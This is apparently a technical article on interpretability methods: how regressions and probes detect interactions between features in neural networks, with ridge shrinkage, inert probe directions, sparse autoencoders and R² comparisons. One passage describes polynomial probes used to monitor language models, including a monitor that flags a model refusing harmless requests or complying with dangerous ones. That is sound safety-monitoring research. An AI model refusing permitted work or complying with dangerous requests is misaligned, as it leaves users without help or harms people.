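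In the simplest case, two independent features, a and b, are each +1 (true) or −1 (false) with equal probability. XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of them is true, which is when ab = −1, so XOR equals −ab. Whichever value a takes, ab is +1 half of the time, so knowing a alone doesn't help predict the product, and neither does knowing b alone. The main effects a and b therefore explain none of the variance in XOR (R² = 0), while the product explains all of it (R² = 1).

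AND, written as 1 when both features are true and 0 otherwise, is

AND = (1 + a + b + ab)/4

If a and b each take the values −1 and +1, their logical AND can be written as (1 + a + b + ab)/4, which is 1 when both are +1 and 0 in the other three cases. The terms a, b and ab have equal weights, so each accounts for a third of the variance when the four cases are equally likely. The main effects a and b therefore give an R² of 2/3, and adding the product ab raises it to 1.

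*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) proves that any function of n features coded ±1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of their 2ⁿ possible products, counting the constant and the single features as products. If the features are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the function's variance is the sum of the squared weights on all the products except the constant. The share of the variance due to each of those products is therefore its squared weight divided by that sum.

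| Function | Formula | Single features | Pairs | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (as ±1) | −ab | 0 | 1 | – |
| AND (as 0 or 1) | (1 + a + b + ab)/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |
| Majority of three (as ±1) | (a + b + c − abc)/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b if a is true, otherwise c | (b + c + ab − ac)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

For the majority function, adding all three pairwise products to the regression does not improve the fit, although a quarter of the variance comes from the three-way interaction. A researcher who tested only pairs would wrongly conclude that the features do not interact. In the last row, a determines which of the other two features matters but has no main effect.

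These shares hold only for features that are true in half of inputs, and many features of real text are rare. If a and b are independent and each is true in just 10% of inputs, main effects account for 78% of the variance of XOR, because a and b are rarely both true and XOR otherwise equals a + b. For AND, the main effects' share falls from 67% to 18%. The researcher's choice of inputs could therefore reduce the R² gain for XOR from 1 to 0.22, even if the network computed exactly the same function.

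### The same function in another coding

Many datasets code features as 0 and 1. The product is then AND, and XOR becomes

XOR = a + b − 2ab

Regressions that predict XOR from fair features give these R² values:

| Features in the regression | Coded ±1 | Coded 0/1 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 0 |
| The product alone | 1 | 1/3 |
| a, b and the product | 1 | 1 |

In the 0/1 coding, the single features alone explain none of the variance, the product alone explains a third, and together they explain all of it. The separate shares don't sum to the total because the product is correlated with the single features in this coding.

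Changing the coding shifts or rescales the features. If one subtracts s from a and t from b, the product becomes

(a − s)(b − t) = ab − ta − sb + st

The extra terms are multiples of a and b, plus a constant. A regression that already includes a, b and an intercept can absorb these terms, so its R² stays the same as long as the ridge penalty is negligible. A regression on the product alone can't absorb them, so its score means little unless the features have been centred. For the same reason, a regression with a three-way product should also include all the pairwise products.

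Changing how the features are coded can change the weights without changing the fit. In the formula for XOR, a has a weight of 1 under 0/1 coding, which is the effect of switching a on while b is off. Under ±1 coding its weight is 0, which is the average effect of a over both values of b. Both weights are correct, so a researcher who reports "the effect of a" should give the coding.

Geneticists have the same problem with epistasis, or interactions between mutations. They can measure a mutation's effect in one reference organism or average it over all combinations of the other mutations. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* takes the second approach, using a −1/+1 coding that measures effects relative to the average genetic background. According to *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, both approaches convert the measurements into an equal number of coefficients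 and lose information only if the higher-order terms are left out.

### Where the product enters

Products can enter the analysis in three places. A product of features can be a regressor for predicting the activations, or the target that a linear probe decodes from them. The researcher can also multiply activations together and feed those products into the probe. Two toy networks with fair ±1 features a and b show why the placement matters. One stores only a and b, and the other also stores their product.

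| Test | Activation (a, b) | Activation (a, b, ab) |
|---|---|---|
| R² gain from adding ab as a regressor | 0 | 1/3 |
| R² of a linear probe for ab | 0 | 1 |
| R² of a probe with products of activations | 1 | 1 |

A product that explains little of the activation's variance improves the fit only slightly when added as a regressor, even if a linear probe can decode it perfectly.

The researcher has to centre the features before using their product as a probe's target. A linear probe on a network that stores only two digits would reach an R² of 0.83 for their raw product, but 0 for the product of the centred digits.

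A linear probe given separate copies of a and b can reach perfect accuracy on AND, since a + b exceeds 1 only when both are true, but its R² is 2/3. With the same inputs, it can get at most three of the four cases of XOR right, so high accuracy on XOR is much better evidence that the network has already combined the two features.

When a probe's features are products of activations, the probe can combine the inputs itself. It scores perfectly on both toy networks, so it can't distinguish a network that has computed XOR from one that has only kept the inputs to XOR.

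Such probes can still be useful for monitoring, where it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe combines the features. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) uses a polynomial in the activation's numbers to monitor language models for safety. It starts with a linear probe, then adds a weight for every pair of numbers and every triple. Stopping after the pairs saves computation. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a full table of pairs has almost 17 million weights.

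*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reduces the computation by training linear probes for simple features and multiplying only their scores. One application is to detect when a model refuses a harmless request or complies with a dangerous one. This mismatch is an XOR between "risky prompt" and "refusal", which a quadratic combination of the two scores can express cleanly but a linear one cannot. The quadratic combination makes a better monitor, but it does not show whether the model itself ever compares the risk with the refusal. For the combinations of linguistic features tested, products of three scores added little beyond products of two.

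### Two features on one axis

A feature may not be a combination of other features, even when a probe needs products of activations to find it. One example comes from a small text classifier made for an interpretability exercise. It labels short texts with eight properties, such as whether they mention food or a country, and gets each one right more than 95% of the time. One of its hidden layers has 64 activations.

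Linear probes on that layer recovered seven of the eight properties almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995 for each. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For "country" the AUC was 0.487, which is no better than guessing. A small neural network used as a probe reached 0.987 for "country", so the layer did contain that information.

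The "country" feature turned out to be on the same axis as "food". The sign of an activation's projection onto the food probe's direction shows whether the text mentions food. The projection is close to zero if the text mentions a country and far from zero otherwise. The square of this one projection predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, about as well as a quadratic probe on eight axes.

This readout is second-order because a square is the product of a number with itself. It ignores sign, so it finds the country but not the food. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) builds a method on readouts of this kind, in which each learned unit measures the energy along a direction, regardless of sign.

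The quadratic probe detected an unusual way of storing "country", but nothing in the classifier suggests that this feature is made from other features. The four combinations of food and country were about equally common in the test data, and no XOR, AND or OR of two other properties matched "country" more than 51.2% of the time.

The same storage would also produce a gain in an encoding regression. In an idealised version, the projection is +3 or −3 in texts without a country and +1 or −1 in texts with one. With food F and country C coded ±1, the projection is then 2F − FC. Food alone accounts for 4/5 of its variance, and the product for the remaining 1/5. A researcher could easily take this for a sign that the network combines food and country, when it has only put two unrelated labels in the same place. (Curvature in how a network stores a sum can create a misleading cross-term too.)

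### Products of learned features

So far the researcher has chosen the features, but a sparse autoencoder learns them from the activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of one fixed vector per feature. Because the decoder is additive, it can only add the vectors for "star" and "coffee" when both are active, so a concept such as "Starbucks" must either have its own feature or be approximated.

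Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add cross-terms to the decoder. If z is the list of feature strengths, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + (terms in zᵢ) + λ₂ (terms in zᵢzⱼ) + λ₃ (terms in zᵢzⱼzₖ)

where b is a constant vector and training sets λ₂ and λ₃ along with the other weights. With both at zero, this is an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The encoder keeps its usual form, so each feature still corresponds to a direction in the activations.

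With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own vector. PolySAE therefore forms weighted sums of the features, squares a small number of them (64 for GPT-2 small) and gives each square a vector. Squaring a sum produces products of pairs of features, since (z₁ + z₂)² = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂². Cubes do the same for triples. The method adds only about 3% to the number of weights in GPT-2 small. It also introduces squares of single features, so any improvement might come partly from nonlinear effects of single features rather than interactions between them.

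The "Starbucks" example comes from a text about beer with espresso. At the word "Starbucks", PolySAE had one active feature for "star" and another for "coffee" and "tea", and its decoder gave this pair a strong interaction. At the same word, an ordinary sparse autoencoder had a feature for "Apple" and "Google". The researchers selected this example from pairs with strong interactions, so it may not be typical.

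Koromilas and colleagues compared the two designs on four language models, with three ways of keeping the features sparse. To measure how clearly the features corresponded to concepts, they classified texts in six datasets using one feature at a time and computed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect classifier. These are the results for the simplest sparsity method, which keeps the 64 strongest features:

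| Language model | F1, ordinary | F1, PolySAE | Squared error, ordinary | Squared error, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 1.59 | 1.65 |

F1 rose by about 8 points on average over all twelve comparisons. The advantage shrank to between 5 and 6 points when the classifier could use five features instead of one. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that PolySAE concentrates information about a concept in fewer features.

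However, the product terms brought no consistent gain in R². Reconstruction error was slightly higher with them in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. This comparison differs slightly from the regression test because each autoencoder learned its own features, and an ordinary one can use some of its features to represent combinations. A proper test would hold one set of features fixed and fit the decoder with and without products.

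The researchers also checked whether the interactions merely reflected which features tend to be active together. Interaction strength had almost no correlation with how often a pair of features occurred together (r = 0.06), whereas the covariance of features in an ordinary autoencoder correlated strongly with it (r = 0.82). The researchers take this as a sign of compositional structure. But covariance measures joint activity, so its high correlation is unsurprising, and random interaction weights would also have given a correlation near zero.

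Changing the activations would give better evidence. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Koromilas and colleagues report that adding the learned interaction directions steers a model's output towards the combined meaning. This effect would be hard to explain if the directions were noise, but it doesn't show that the model normally forms the meaning by combining the two features.

Two features that an additive decoder sums in an activation may still reinforce or suppress each other in later layers. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) therefore measures additivity in the model's response. It removes or keeps different subsets of features, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and compares the features' joint effect with the sum of their separate effects.

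## What the ridge penalty does to cross-terms

The toy examples so far assumed a negligible ridge penalty, but a regression with many products usually needs a substantial one. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a regression on the features and all these products has 1,350 columns. With only 1,000 inputs, there are more weights than data points, and ordinary least squares has no unique solution. But the penalty tends to shrink the weights on products of rare features most, so it can hide a real interaction.

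### The weight along one direction

Take a single column z and a target f, both with a mean of zero. Ridge regression picks the weight w that minimises

Σ(wzᵢ − fᵢ)² + λw²

The derivative is zero when w(Σzᵢ² + λ) = Σzᵢfᵢ. Dividing both sides by the number of inputs, n, gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

Without the penalty, the weight on a column z would be cov(z, f)/var(z). Ridge regression multiplies this weight by var(z)/(var(z) + λ/n). A column keeps half of its weight if its variance equals λ/n, and 99% if its variance is 99 times λ/n.

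Real regressions have many columns, often correlated. The formula then applies to the principal directions, which are perpendicular combinations of the columns that are uncorrelated with one another. The squared error therefore contains no terms that mix two directions, and one can solve for each direction's weight separately. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the formula this way for decoding probes, where the columns are the numbers in the activation. In an encoding regression, the columns are the features and their products, but the algebra is the same.

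Because the formula contains λ/n, the same λ is a weaker penalty in a larger dataset. When λ is 100, λ/n is 0.1 with 1,000 inputs and 0.01 with 10,000, so a reported λ means little without n.

### Rare products

Suppose two independent features, coded 0 and 1, are each active in 5% of inputs, and λ/n is 0.01. Each feature has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so when it is fitted alone, the ridge penalty shrinks its weight to 0.0475/0.0575, or 83%, of the unpenalized value. Their product is active in only 0.25% of inputs and has a variance of about 0.0025, so by the same calculation its weight shrinks to about 20%.

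This shrinkage also lowers R². A regression that keeps a fraction s of a column's correct weight leaves (1 − s)² of that column's contribution unexplained, which is 3% for a single feature and 64% for the product.

If one centres the two features before multiplying them, the product is uncorrelated with both, and the formula holds for all the columns in one regression. These are the results, with a triple product of three such features added:

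| Column | Variance | Weight kept | Contribution explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0.0475 | 83% | 97% |
| Product of two | 0.0023 | 18% | 33% |
| Product of three | 0.0001 | 1% | 2% |

If an interaction between two such features accounts for 0.30 of a unit's variance, the R² gain would therefore be only about 0.10, even with unlimited data at this λ/n.

With a ridge penalty, the coding of the features also matters, although it doesn't affect the fit of the full regression without a penalty. With λ/n still at 0.01, switching from 0/1 to ±1 doubles the spread of each feature and quadruples that of the centred product. The product then keeps 78% of its weight instead of 18%.

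The penalty can also shrink single features more than their products. If the features are digits from 0 to 9, each has a variance of 8.25, and the product of two centred digits has a variance of 68. With λ/n = 1, a single digit keeps 89% of its weight and the product keeps 99%. The penalty shrinks columns with little variance the most, and products of rare 0/1 features have very little.

### Standardizing the columns

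The usual remedy is to standardize each column by centring it and dividing it by its standard deviation. Every column then has a variance of 1, and in the example the single features and the product all keep 99% of their weight. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that for uncorrelated 0/1 features, standardizing makes shrinkage independent of how often a feature is active. They also recommend centring the features before multiplying them. Otherwise the product is correlated with the single features, and the penalty affects how the regression divides the effect among them.

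Standardizing has a cost when the product is rare and noisy. Among 10,000 inputs, the two features in the example are active together in only about 25, so the product's weight rests largely on 25 activations. If the noise in the activation has a standard deviation of 1, the estimates behave as follows:

| True weight of the product | Estimate without standardizing | Estimate with standardizing |
|---|---|---|
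| 0.3 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.21 |

The figure after ± is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. The estimate is consistently too small without standardizing. Standardizing makes it right on average, but it then varies widely. As a result, standardizing lowers the mean squared error when the true weight is 0.3 and raises it when the true weight is 0.1.

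Larsson and Wallin prove a general version of this trade-off. As a 0/1 feature becomes rarer, the variance of its ridge weight grows without limit if the column is standardized and falls to zero if it is left unscaled. Their proofs assume uncorrelated features, but they found similar patterns in simulations with correlated ones. The scaling that gave the best predictions differed across three real datasets, and they suggest tuning the amount of scaling on held-out data.

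Rescaling a cross-term cannot help estimate its weight if the product is zero on every input. With 1,000 inputs and 20 independent features, each active on 5% of inputs, about 16 of the 190 pairs and 1,000 of the 1,140 triples would never be active together. Ridge regression gives an all-zero column a weight of zero regardless of how the network would respond to that combination. Generating inputs that contain the rare combinations helps more than any adjustment to the penalty.

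### Choosing λ

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version, in which researchers try values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, score each on training data left out of the fit, and average the scores over several splits. They then refit on all the training data with the best λ.

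The final R² has to come from inputs that were not used to choose the penalties. For example, in *Neural encoding of biomechanically (im)possible human movements in occipitotemporal cortex*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, the researchers held out 40 stimuli in each round for the final test and split the other 80 into 60 for fitting and 20 for choosing the penalties.

A cross-term test needs a separate λ for each feature family. A λ chosen for the 1,350-column family would probably be too strong for the 20 single features, which would lower their R² and exaggerate the gain from adding products. A λ chosen for the single features would probably be too weak for the larger family, so the probe would use the products to fit noise and the gain would come out too small.

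Choosing λ separately for each family solves only part of the problem, because one penalty still covers both the single features and the products in the larger family. A penalty strong enough to keep the 1,330 products from overfitting also shrinks the coefficients of the 20 single features. The larger family can then score lower than the smaller one on held-out data, even when some of the products matter.

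### A separate penalty for the products

Banded ridge regression gives each group of columns its own penalty. With the single features in X₁ and the products in X₂, it minimises

‖y − X₁b₁ − X₂b₂‖² + λ₁‖b₁‖² + λ₂‖b₂‖²

where b₁ and b₂ are the two lists of weights and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The name comes from brain imaging, where researchers predict the activity of each voxel (a small volume of the brain) from several sets of features at once. Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant (2019), in *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors*, introduced it there as an alternative to ordinary ridge regression, which in effect assumes that all weights come from the same bell curve. Banded ridge lets the width of the curve differ between groups. Statisticians had already proposed the same model under other names, according to Dupré la Tour and colleagues.

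The method is equivalent to dividing each group's columns by the square root of its λ and then running ordinary ridge regression with a λ of 1. In the example with two rare features, setting λ₂ to 0.0475 times λ₁ would let the centred product keep 83% of its weight, the same share as the single features do. But all products in a group share one λ, so the penalty still shrinks the rarest of them most unless the researcher also standardizes.

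If the products don't improve prediction, cross-validation can select a very large λ₂, which pushes their weights towards zero and leaves roughly the regression on single features. Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed this kind of selection in recordings from a person watching short films, where they predicted activity in 85,483 voxels from 22 sets of features, ranging from motion in the picture to the meaning of the speech. For the best-predicted voxels, ordinary ridge regression spread its predictions over the equivalent of about 2 to 10 sets, and banded ridge over about 1 to 4. Banded ridge also predicted held-out activity better.

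The drawback of giving each group its own penalty is the extra computation. With 30 candidate values for each penalty, two groups require 900 combinations, and three (single features, pairs and triples) require 27,000. Dupré la Tour and colleagues consider a full grid search impractical beyond three or four groups and offer faster methods, but a cross-term test rarely needs more than three groups.

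Overlapping groups also make the penalties harder to interpret. If two groups carry the same information, cross-validation gives no reason to favor one, and the split between them may depend on details such as where the search started. In natural data, products can be highly correlated with single features. A large λ₂ then shows that the products did not improve prediction on these inputs, but not that the activation contains no interaction.

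### Accurate probes that point in inert directions

Cross-validation finds the λ that gives the best predictions. Researchers also use a probe's weights as a direction in activation space, and move the activation along it to see how the network responds. Emneby, Yocum and Allen found that the best-predicting probe can be useless for this purpose. They studied decoding probes, so the variances that matter here are those of the activation.

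Their theory starts from the formula for w. Suppose the activation varies slightly along some direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample, the covariance between the two will still not be exactly zero. Its typical size is σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activation along that direction and of the target. Least squares divides this by σᵥ², which gives a weight of about

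σ_f / (σᵥ√n)

Without a penalty, the weight grows as the activation varies less along the direction. A ridge penalty keeps the divisor in the weight's formula from falling below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero instead.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The activation has one useful direction, with a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, and one irrelevant direction, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The irrelevant direction will typically have a covariance of about 0.00001 with the target by chance.

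| | Weight on useful direction | Weight on irrelevant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ridge, λ/n = 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.001 |

The irrelevant direction barely affects the least-squares predictions, since a weight of 10 on something that varies by 0.001 moves them by only 0.01. The problem therefore barely shows up in R². But over 99% of the squared weight is on that direction, so the probe's weight vector points almost entirely in the wrong direction.

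A researcher might try to raise the probe's prediction by 1 with the smallest possible change to the activation. For the least-squares probe, that change is 0.1 along the irrelevant direction and 0.005 along the useful one. For the ridge probe, it is about 2 along the useful direction, which is much more likely to affect the output.

As the ridge penalty λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, so a direction with high variance but no covariance with the target gets no weight. For a single feature, the weights in this limit point in the same direction as those of an encoding regression, which are the same covariances divided by the feature's variance.

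### Tests on two transformers

Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on two networks. The first was the small transformer in which Shai, Marzen and colleagues had decoded an ideal observer's probabilities for three hidden states. Emneby's team recorded its activations for every possible sequence of one to eight tokens and fitted probes to the same probabilities. They then shifted the activation so that the probe would give a chosen set of probabilities, and compared the network's next-token predictions with the correct predictions for those probabilities.

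The second network was Llama-2-7B. The researchers used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted probes to predict the person's birth year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. For the intervention, they replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's activation. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the second person's.

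In both networks they compared three methods:

- least squares
- ridge regression, with the λ that gave the best intervention results
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from the results of interventions instead of from decoding

Probe loss is the mean squared error in decoding, and intervention loss is the mean squared error of the output after the intervention. The last column gives the angle to the DAS direction, or to the DAS plane in the small transformer, where the probabilities require two dimensions.

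| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
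| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probe decoded best in both networks, but changes along its direction had almost no effect on the output. In Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge roughly halved that loss, and in the small transformer it reduced the loss about a hundredfold.

The agreement between ridge and DAS is the most persuasive result. The researchers used interventions to choose among about a dozen values of λ, but fitted each ridge probe only to decode. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 26.3° is very unlikely to be chance.

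Testing on held-out data revealed the problem in only one of the two networks. When the researchers fitted the Llama-2-7B probes on 80% of the prompts, the least-squares loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe decoded held-out sequences about ten times better than ridge (0.00043 against 0.0049), but intervening with it still had no effect. Choosing between these two probes by held-out R² would therefore have meant using the wrong one for interventions.

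The distribution of the weights fits the theory. In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ carried 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. In Llama-2-7B, the weight was spread over many directions, which might have had an effect in combination. The researchers used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 directions with the largest weights and found none that influenced the output. However, those 100 directions held only 35% of the squared weight, so the search was not exhaustive.

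In Llama-2-7B, the ridge probe gave little weight to the top principal direction, even though that direction had about 6,700 times the variance of the probe's own direction. Ridge was therefore not just finding the directions with the most variance.

As λ increased, decoding got steadily worse, while intervention loss first fell and then rose. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best intervention results. This is sensible for a probe whose direction matters, though it requires knowing what the output should be after the intervention. Held-out prediction is still the appropriate criterion for choosing λ when comparing the R² of feature families.

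The researchers acknowledge several limits. Even the best ridge probes gave only partial control over the output, and the study included just one large language model. The theory covers regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes used in practice are classifiers. It explains why least squares is likely to go wrong but does not guarantee that ridge will find directions the network uses. The small transformer's data covered every sequence, so chance covariance from sampling cannot explain the inert probe, and the researchers do not say where the covariance came from.

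None of their targets was a product of features, but the formula applies to any target. A least-squares probe could therefore decode a × b with a high R² along a direction that has no effect on the output.

### The case for least squares

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) instead call least squares the "cleaner choice" for steering. They trained a network to compress molecules, written as strings of symbols, into 256 numbers and to reconstruct the molecules from them. Then they fitted linear probes for chemical properties and steered by moving along each probe's direction, to see whether the reconstructed molecules changed as intended. They argue that ridge is better for prediction, but that its penalty may shrink or rotate the weight vector.

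The penalty rotates the vector, but whether this makes steering worse has to be tested by experiment. Elabid and colleagues used least squares in all of their steering experiments, so they could not show that ridge would have done worse. They compared the two methods only by R², and ridge scored higher on all 14 properties, with an average of 0.741 against 0.707.

(The gap in R² is itself puzzling. With about 635,000 training molecules and only 256 weights per probe, least squares should lose almost nothing to overfitting. The two sets of regressions probably differed in something besides the penalty.)

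Still, their least-squares directions changed six properties, including the number of heavy atoms and solubility in fat, fairly steadily and as intended across 50 starting molecules. When the researchers refitted the probes on 100 random resamples of the data, the direction for nearly every property stayed almost the same.

The amount of data may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Elabid and colleagues had about 2,500 molecules per activation dimension, while the Llama-2-7B experiment had about two prompts per dimension. By the formula for chance weights, the larger sample alone would make those weights about nine times smaller along a direction of the same variance. But plentiful data is not always enough, since the least-squares probe in the small transformer was inert even though the researchers had fitted it to every possible sequence.

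Emneby and colleagues ran the only experiments that directly compare the two methods by intervention, and ridge did better. Least squares may do just as well when there are thousands of inputs per dimension and no direction has a tiny variance. A researcher can check the second condition by measuring the variance of the activation along the probe's direction. In both of Emneby and colleagues' networks, this variance was more than a hundred times smaller for least squares than for ridge.

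## Comparing R² across feature families

An R² gain compares two feature families, so what it shows depends on which two the researcher picks. Suppose a task has three independent features, a, b and c, each +1 (true) or −1 (false) with equal probability, and the answer is (a XOR b) AND c. A composing network would first compute the intermediate variable z = −ab, the XOR of a and b, and then combine it with c. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the answer is

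(1 + z)(1 + c)/4 = (1 − ab + c − abc)/4

If one unit of the network outputs this answer, the terms ab, c and abc each account for a third of its variance. With all eight inputs equally common and a negligible ridge penalty, encoding regressions on that unit give these results:

| Feature family | Number of features | R² |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 1/3 |
| a, b, c and all pairs | 6 | 2/3 |
| a, b, c, all pairs and the triple (saturated) | 7 | 1 |
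| z, c | 2 | 2/3 |
| z, c, zc | 3 | 1 |

Adding pairwise products to the single features raises R² by a third. All of this gain comes from ab, so the unit responds to a and b in combination. Adding the triple product raises R² by another third, a gain that a test without it would miss.

The saturated family fits every function of three inputs, so we learn nothing about the unit from its score of 1. The family of z, c and zc also scores 1, which is informative because this family fits only functions in which a and b affect the output through their XOR, if at all. Only 14 of the 254 non-constant yes-or-no functions of three inputs meet that condition. Other families of the same size score lower on this unit. R² is 5/9 with "a AND b" in place of z, and 1/3 with a in place of z.

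The researcher has to choose z before seeing the results, because someone who tries enough candidates will find one that fits. Using the answer itself as the only feature gives an R² of 1. Even choosing z in advance doesn't identify the mechanism, since a lookup table with the same output would produce the same five scores.

### Unique and shared variance

When features are correlated, the gain from adding one depends on what the regression already contains. Researchers therefore split the explained variance of two families, A and B, into parts:

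- unique to A = R²(A and B together) − R²(B)
- unique to B = R²(A and B together) − R²(A)
- shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B together)

Suppose family A contains the features a, b and c, and family B contains z and c. A has an R² of 1/3, B has an R² of 2/3, and the two combined have an R² of 2/3. None of the explained variance is unique to A. A third of the total variance is unique to B, and another third, contributed by c, is shared.

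Two families can explain some of the same variance without having a feature in common. If z and c had a correlation of 0.5 in the test inputs, a regression on z alone would reach an R² of 0.25 for a unit that outputs only c. All of that 0.25 would be shared with c, and z's unique part would be zero.

The shared variance can be negative. For XOR with features coded 0 and 1, the single features alone explain none of the variance, their product alone explains 1/3, and together they explain all of it, so the formula gives 0 + 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. Since a portion of variance cannot be negative, the shared variance is only the result of a subtraction.

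In a cross-term test, the R² gain is the share of variance that only the products explain. This is cautious, because any variance that the products and the single features both explain counts towards the single features.

### The ceiling

Real activations also vary with things that the features leave out, such as the wording of a prompt. If the saturated family reaches an R² of 0.60, no function of the chosen features can do better, and a smaller family with an R² of 0.40 has captured two thirds of the variance that those features can explain. Without this upper limit for comparison, an R² of 0.40 could mean either that the smaller family lacks important interactions or that the activations mostly depend on things outside the chosen features.

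Estimating the ceiling requires several inputs per combination. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations with five inputs each, and the true ceiling is 0.60. The saturated family estimates each combination's mean from only five noisy activations, so its R² is about 0.68 on the data used for fitting and 0.52 on held-out data. A smaller family could then score above this estimated ceiling on held-out data. With 20 inputs per combination, the saturated family's held-out R² would be 0.58.

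*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* avoids this difficulty because, for a given text, the model's response depends only on which features the researcher keeps. The ceiling is therefore 1. The paper reports the share of variance that the best approximation of a given order leaves unexplained, rather than a gain. If three features affected a response as a, b and c affect the answer above, single-feature effects would leave two thirds of the variance unexplained, and adding pairs would reduce that to one third.

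### Averaging over units

There are two common ways to combine the R² scores of a layer's units. One is to average them. The other is to pool the units, computing a single R² from their total squared error and total variance, so that units with more variance count for more.

Suppose a layer has two units, one equal to 3c and the other equal to ab. The single features explain all of the first and none of the second. The average R² is 0.5, but the pooled R² is 0.9, because the first unit has nine times the variance. Adding ab to the regression raises the average R² by 0.5 and the pooled R² by 0.1.

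The average also depends on the axes. Rotating the two units by 45 degrees gives (3c + ab)/√2 and (3c − ab)/√2. The single features explain 90% of the variance in each, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.9 even though the layer contains the same information, while the pooled figure stays at 0.9. Pooling is therefore safer when the individual axes have no special meaning.

A single low-variance unit can also distort the average R². Its R² on held-out data can be hugely negative, and one score of −50 lowers the average of a hundred units by about 0.5. But pooling can hide an interaction in a low-variance unit that later layers depend on, so it's worth reporting both the average and the pooled R².

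### Gains from pure noise

Twenty features have 190 pairwise products. If a researcher replaced those products with 190 columns of random numbers and fitted the columns to 1,000 activations by least squares, the expected R² on the data used for the fit would be 190/999, or about 0.19. Once the mean is subtracted, 1,000 data points can vary in only 999 independent directions, so each random column accounts for 1/999 of the variance on average.

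The same happens when we add useless products to useful features. If the 20 single features have an R² of 0.5, the products fit about 190/979 of the remaining half of the variance, for an apparent gain of nearly 0.10.

The sign reverses on held-out data, where the 190 random columns alone would have an R² of about −0.24, because every prediction includes noise that the regression fitted in training. A ridge penalty makes this R² less negative but also shrinks the estimates of the real effects.

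To check whether a gain in R² comes only from adding more features, the researcher can shuffle the rows of the product columns together and leave the single features in place. The shuffled columns keep the number, variances and mutual correlations of the real products but have no connection to the activations. The gain from the real products should clearly exceed the gain from the shuffled ones. This controls for the size of the family, but it can't show that the products are the right ones. To test that, the researcher should compare them with a family of equal size based on a different hypothesis, such as one that uses a AND b in place of a XOR b.

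### Networks that have learned nothing

Random weights are enough to produce cross-terms. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is a + b, with each feature coded as +1 for true and −1 for false, the output is 2 when both are true and 0 in the other three cases. This output is twice the AND of a and b, and a third of its variance comes from their interaction. In a layer of such units, cross-terms would raise R² substantially even before training, so cross-term tests need an untrained baseline just as additive scores do.

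A network trained on scrambled data is a stricter control, because it has adapted to the vocabulary but not to the structure. One researcher trained small transformers on seven kinds of sequence, including Othello games, music by Bach, city routes, maze paths and web-server logs. The researcher also trained control networks on data with the tokens shuffled either within each sequence, which preserves co-occurrence, or across the whole collection.

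For city routes, a decoding probe for the walker's grid cell scored 0.51 to 0.55 higher in the trained network than in an untrained one, but only 0.01 higher after training on globally shuffled data. When the researcher transplanted activations from one route into another, most of the effect was already present at the embedding, before any transformer layer had run. The vectors for individual tokens contained most of the information about location and left little for the layers to compute, so the probe's higher score is weaker evidence that the network tracks location than it looks.

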